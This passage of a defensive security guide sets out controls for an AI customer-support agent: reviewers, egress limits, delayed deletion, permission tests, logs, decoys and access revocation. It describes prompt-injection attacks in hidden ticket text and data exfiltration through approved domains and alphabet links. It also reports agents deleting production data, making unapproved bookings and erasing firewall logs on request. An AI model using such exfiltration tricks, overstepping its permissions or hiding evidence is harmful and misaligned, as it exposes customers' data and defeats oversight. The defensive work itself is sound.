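If the reviewer is also a language model, it may share the first model's weakness. When it reads the ticket to judge whether a refund is justified, the white text can include instructions for it too. Ji and colleagues cite earlier attacks that compromised the defending model along with the agent. The shop could show the reviewer only Maya's request and the proposed tool call. Hidden text would then have no direct way to reach the reviewer, though the agent might still copy some of it into the `reason` field of a refund. The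 reviewer would also have less information for judging the refund.

Two reviewers can also miss the same things even when neither is under attack. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 15%. They refused only six of the 116 that it missed, or 5%, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

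Sometimes a harmful action looks normal. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The malicious helper steals whatever it can reach, but the command resembles thousands of legitimate ones. He agrees that automatic review is better than constant approval prompts, but would still rather run agents where they can't access anything harmful. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

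### Limits on outgoing connections

A network limit applies regardless of how any model classifies an action. A firewall outside the agent's environment lets traffic through to a few approved destinations and drops the rest. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, similarly restricts the requests ChatGPT can make to the outside world. This makes it harder for stolen data to leave, though hidden instructions can still affect an answer. Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it enforces fixed rules without relying on an AI system that an attacker could mislead.

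He has also collected examples of data escaping through destinations that somebody had approved:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity came with a list of permitted sites. One of them let anyone create an address that recorded incoming requests, so an attacker could read whatever the agent sent there.
- Salesforce's agent could show images from an approved domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customers' details in the image addresses.
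- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside sites, and opening one sent data to the attacker from the user's own computer.

Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. This prevented Claude from leaking secrets by putting them in an address it had made up. Ayush Paul got around the restriction with a site whose pages had one link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, and the site's log recorded each letter as a separate, innocent-looking request. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

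The shop's harness needs to reach only the database, the broker and the company that runs the model, so its list can be short. The shop should also display the agent's text without images or clickable links, in replies to customers and on Maya's screen. These measures don't prevent a false refund, because the request goes to the shop's own database.

### Delaying what can't be undone

Delayed deletion gives a company time to reverse a bad deletion that nobody caught beforehand. A deletion request only marks the data, and the service erases it after a fixed wait. Railway now waits 48 hours when a deletion comes through its API. PocketOS's agent deleted the production volume on a Friday and customers noticed on Saturday morning, so a 48-hour wait would have given the company time to cancel the deletion.

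Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed, so a shorter wait would already have ended and the data would be gone. The wait should be longer than the longest period when nobody is watching. The agent's credential also mustn't allow anyone to shorten the wait or finalise the deletion, or an attacker using it would do so.

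Railway's delay applies only to deleting whole volumes. It doesn't stop an agent from running `DELETE FROM orders`, which looks like ordinary database activity to the hosting company. If an agent has to remove records, the shop can withhold the delete permission and let the agent fill in a `deleted_at` column instead. The shop's programs then ignore those rows, and a separate job erases them after 30 days. This uses more storage and may be unsuitable for personal data that a customer has asked the shop to erase promptly.

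The program that pays refunds could also hold each one for a day, which would give Maya time to notice 40 requests from one customer. Honest customers would get their money a day later.

| What happened | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume | Yes, during the waiting period |
| It deleted or overwrote rows | Yes, if a backup or an earlier version exists, but later changes may be lost |
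| It requested a false refund | Yes, until the payment goes out |
| The shop paid a false refund | Only if it can recover the money |
| The agent leaked a password | The shop can revoke it, but can't undo what a thief has already done with it |
| It leaked customers' records | No |

A company with time for only a few strict checks should therefore apply them to anything that leaves the system, and rely more on delays and backups for deletions.

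## Testing the design, detecting misuse and revoking access

One forgotten permission can undo a careful design, and the person who forgot it is unlikely to notice by rereading the configuration. Before the shop connects its support agent to real customers, someone should try everything an attacker might try and see what works.

### A test that leaves out the model

The tester works in the test copy of the shop's database, which contains only invented customers, and takes the model's place. She types the tool calls herself and sends them through the real harness, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model would agree to make them. For each call, she records what she could read, change or destroy. She repeats the test from three positions, since an attacker may control more than the model's output:

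1. As the model, she sends any tool call with any arguments.
2. As a password thief, she connects to the database directly, without the harness.
3. As an intruder on the harness's machine, she logs in to its operating-system account, searches for credentials and tries each one. Here she should send only harmless read requests, because a credential from a test environment may also work in production, as the one at PocketOS did.

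When she connects directly, a script can do most of the work by trying all 160 combinations of table and operation, of which the agent's role should allow three. The script should also try to create a table, run every stored function and empty tables with `TRUNCATE`. It can easily mistake a permitted operation for a forbidden one:

- PostgreSQL refuses `SELECT *` if a role may read only some of a table's columns, so the script has to try each column separately.
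- `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 4417` needs permission to read `id` as well as permission to delete. A role that could empty the whole table might fail this narrower command. The script should therefore try the deletion without a condition and then roll it back.
- A deletion can fail because another table refers to the row. Only a permission error counts as a refusal.

The tester then compares her results with the reach that the shop worked out on paper. If she can do more than the paper predicts, the design fails even if the extra access looks harmless, because the graph missed a path and may have missed others. But a match is not enough for a pass. On paper, a thief with the database password can read all 200,000 customers' orders, and a test that read every invented customer's orders would confirm that prediction exactly. The shop also needs to decide in advance what it will accept:

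| Attempt | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 160 combinations | Only the three planned ones work | Any other works |
| Look up orders for two customers in turn | Each lookup returns only that customer's orders | Either lookup returns the other's |
| Request a refund on a stranger's order | Permission error | The request appears in `refunds` |
| Add a refund already marked as approved | Permission error | The row appears |
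| Use the harness's credential from another program, without a customer's token | No orders come back | Any order comes back |
| Delete a backup or a log entry with any credential found | Permission error | The deletion works |
| Handle an ordinary ticket and refund request | Both work | Either fails |

To pass the test with the harness's credential, the shop has to install the small service that checks each customer's token.

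The lookup for two customers catches a fault that a test with a single ticket would miss. Many programs keep a database connection open and reuse it. If the harness sets the customer's number for the whole connection and then fails to set it for the next ticket, that ticket's query returns the previous customer's orders. Setting the number with `SET LOCAL` avoids this, because PostgreSQL discards the value when the transaction ends.

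The shop should run the test again whenever someone changes a tool, a table or a role, because a new database function alone could give the model more access.

### Why a model's refusals prove little

If the tester had left the model in place and asked it to delete every order, the model would probably have refused. The shop would not have learned whether the role had permission to delete orders, and any such permission would have remained.

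A model that refuses a long run of test attacks may still give in to a later one. If a model gives in to 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, it has about a 5% chance of refusing 300 in a row, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The tester's attacks may also be weaker than a real attacker's, and the shop may later switch to another model.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) give further reasons for caution in their joint paper, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and the same prompt can lead to different actions. Small changes in a test's wording can also change its result. The agencies conclude that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

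They still recommend attacking the model in a sandbox. The shop should do this too, to get a rough idea of how often an attack might succeed, because the test without the model shows only the worst outcome of a successful attack.

### What to log

Each request should leave a record of which agent made it, for whom, with which credential, what it tried to do and what happened:

```json
{
  "time": "14:02:11",
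  "agent": "support-agent",
  "requester": "customer 20931",
  "credential": "orders-service-key-07",
  "operation": "get_orders",
  "result": "allowed, 3 rows"
}
```

The `credential` field contains only the key's name, so someone who reads the log can't use the key. The number of rows in `result` distinguishes a successful read of three rows from one of 200,000.

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of an attack. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

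The harness has to report its tool calls, and it can send them to a log service in a separate account that accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted. An attacker who controls the harness could still send false entries or none, so the database should also keep its own log. If the harness reports three lookups in an hour and the database recorded 4,000, somebody should stop the agent. The agencies similarly recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

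Logs of everything a model reads and writes can become very large, and the agencies admit that much of the content is repetitive. The six fields above take little space, so the shop can keep them for a year or more and delete the full transcripts sooner.

### When misuse looks like work

The log entry above would look the same if a hidden instruction had caused the lookup. Security software often flags departures from a learned pattern of normal activity, but an attacker using a valid credential may never depart from that pattern. The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log attributes these actions to the trusted agent, so they look legitimate and take longer to detect.

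Mistakes can look just as ordinary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. If the booking system accepted each request, a search for refused requests would have found nothing.

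Refusals are a good signal for an agent with a few fixed tools, because the database should almost never refuse its requests. If ordinary tickets keep failing on the same column, the role probably lacks a permission it needs. Refusals across a dozen unrelated tables suggest that someone is exploring the database. The signal is weaker for an agent that writes its own SQL, since models write faulty queries even when no one is attacking.

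A decoy credential is a working login or key that nobody has a reason to use. It has no useful permissions, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The shop could put one in an old-looking configuration file on the harness's machine, where an intruder or a straying agent would find it. At PocketOS, a decoy might have alerted Crane, but only if the agent had tried it before the real token. The decoy should belong to an otherwise empty account, so a mistake in its permissions exposes nothing.

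Decoy customers work similarly. Suppose the shop adds 20 invented customers to its production database, one in every 10,000 customer numbers. The decoys never write in, so the agent should never look them up. If the row rules fail and a thief copies customers in order, he reaches a decoy within 10,000 records. PostgreSQL can't run a trigger when someone reads a row, so the service in front of the database has to check for decoys and cut off the connection.

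Neither kind of decoy detects an attacker who stays within the agent's ordinary work. For example, a tampered model that copies the records of customers who write in would never touch a decoy.

### What half an hour costs

If an attacker copies 50 records a second and the shop takes 30 minutes to stop him, he gets

50 × 60 × 30 = 90,000 records

At that speed he would have all 200,000 customers in about 67 minutes. The shop's agent deals with 300 customers a day, so the service could limit it to two customers' records a minute without disrupting an ordinary day:

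| Time until the shop stops the attack | At 50 records a second | At 2 records a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,000 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 90,000 | 60 |
| 67 minutes | About 200,000 | 134 |
| 1 week | 200,000 | 20,160 |

Over half an hour, the limit cuts the loss by a factor of 1,500. It helps much less if nobody notices the attack for a week, so the shop might add a daily limit of 500, which would cap the week's loss at 3,500. During a big sale the agent could reach either limit, and honest customers would have to wait.

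The limit has to count records, because a single query can return all 200,000. The database should also accept the agent's role only from the service's machine, or someone who stole the password could bypass the limit. A limit on reading does not prevent deletion, which may need only one request.

The alternative is to stop the attack sooner. With the decoy customers and an automatic cutoff, the thief who copies in order gets at most 10,000 records even at full speed, since he reaches the first decoy within 200 seconds. A false alarm would also stop the agent, but the shop can accept this because its staff can answer tickets by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent that behaves unexpectedly, and warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

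### Revoking access, in order

After an alarm, the shop should take the following steps in this order. If it replaces its passwords before stopping the agent, the attacker might receive the new ones.

1. Stop the agent. This includes its sub-agents and scheduled jobs, since either could start it again. Keep the machine's disk and the agent's saved conversations for the investigation. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists a way to interrupt or halt an agent among the safeguards a company may need.

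2. Revoke its tokens and logins. A thief with a copied credential doesn't need the agent, so this should follow within seconds, ideally from the same script. Refresh tokens come first, because a thief can exchange them for new access tokens. Some backends check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they will accept a stolen token until it expires, and the shop may have to block the agent's identity there as well. In PostgreSQL, disabling a login leaves existing connections open, and a separate command closes them:

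```sql
ALTER ROLE support_agent NOLOGIN;

SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'support_agent';
```

3. Replace every secret within the agent's reach. The list comes from the graph, not from the log, because an attacker may have read a file without leaving a record. Start with credentials that can create or read others, and work from a machine the attacker couldn't have touched. Then try each old secret to confirm that it no longer works. This check might have caught the master key that LiteLLM's developers missed.

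4. Look for new accounts and keys. SecureFlag gives the example of an IT agent that keeps an administrator's SSH credentials after a maintenance job. Another user later gets the agent to create a new administrator account with them. Replacing the SSH key wouldn't close that account. The shop should compare every account, key, approved application, scheduled job and database function with its inventory. If anything is new, someone should remove it, work out what it could reach, and return to the previous step.

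5. Restore the data from a backup that the agent could not touch. The newest backup may already contain the attacker's changes, so the shop needs one from before the first suspicious request in the log. The malicious ticket may be in that backup too. Somebody has to remove it before the agent starts again, or the agent could read it and repeat the attack.

A shared credential makes the second step harder, because people may hesitate to stop every agent that uses it. A short-lived credential helps if everyone is asleep, because it expires without anyone acting. The shop should rehearse the whole procedure in its test copy and time it. At 50 records a second, every minute spent looking for the right page in a hosting dashboard exposes another 3,000 records.

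### Two yardsticks for a reviewer

The United States' cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in its 30 pages. A reviewer could start with these:

| What the agencies recommend | What the shop could show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum privileges for each task | Results of the 160 attempts | How to establish the minimum |
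| A separate identity and keys for each agent | A role that nothing else uses | What to do if a service accepts only one shared key |
| No write access to logs | A failed attempt to delete an entry | How long to keep logs |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Maya's approval of refunds above £50 | Where "high impact" begins |
| Tested procedures for a compromised agent | A timed rehearsal | The order of the steps and how quickly to finish them |

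The agencies don't rank their recommendations, and a company with one developer can't follow all of them. It should prioritize those that restrict access over those that try to influence the model, such as written "do-not-do" rules. PocketOS's agent had rules of that sort when it deleted the database.

In the strictest sentence of their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out the shop's agent, which reads personal data and requests payments. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some companies to use agents for riskier tasks. A reviewer should record that the shop does so and who accepted the risk.

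OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, covers less ground but gives more concrete tests. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The shop's original `run_query` tool had too many functions because it accepted any SQL, and the administrator credential had too many permissions. An agent that paid refunds without any outside check would have too much autonomy. OWASP also says the backend, not the model, should decide whether to allow each request. It says logging and rate limits reduce damage but don't prevent it, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

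OWASP has since published a 2026 edition, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk.

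A separate OWASP list, published in December 2025, covers agents and includes an entry on identity and privilege abuse. OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped write it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by a company that sells defences against this risk, recommends credentials that cover one task for a limited time and a new authorization check for each action. SecureFlag adds that an agent should keep each user's session separate and clear its memory between tasks. The lookup for two customers tests part of this advice. A reviewer could also have one user give the agent a password, then try to get the agent to use it in a second user's session.

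The Five Eyes document and the OWASP lists are not binding. CISA describes the Five Eyes document as guidance, and the document's disclaimer says the material is general and rejects liability for losses. OWASP has no power to enforce its lists. A large customer or an insurer could still require either in a contract, and the shop should then ask for definitions of terms such as "high impact" before signing.
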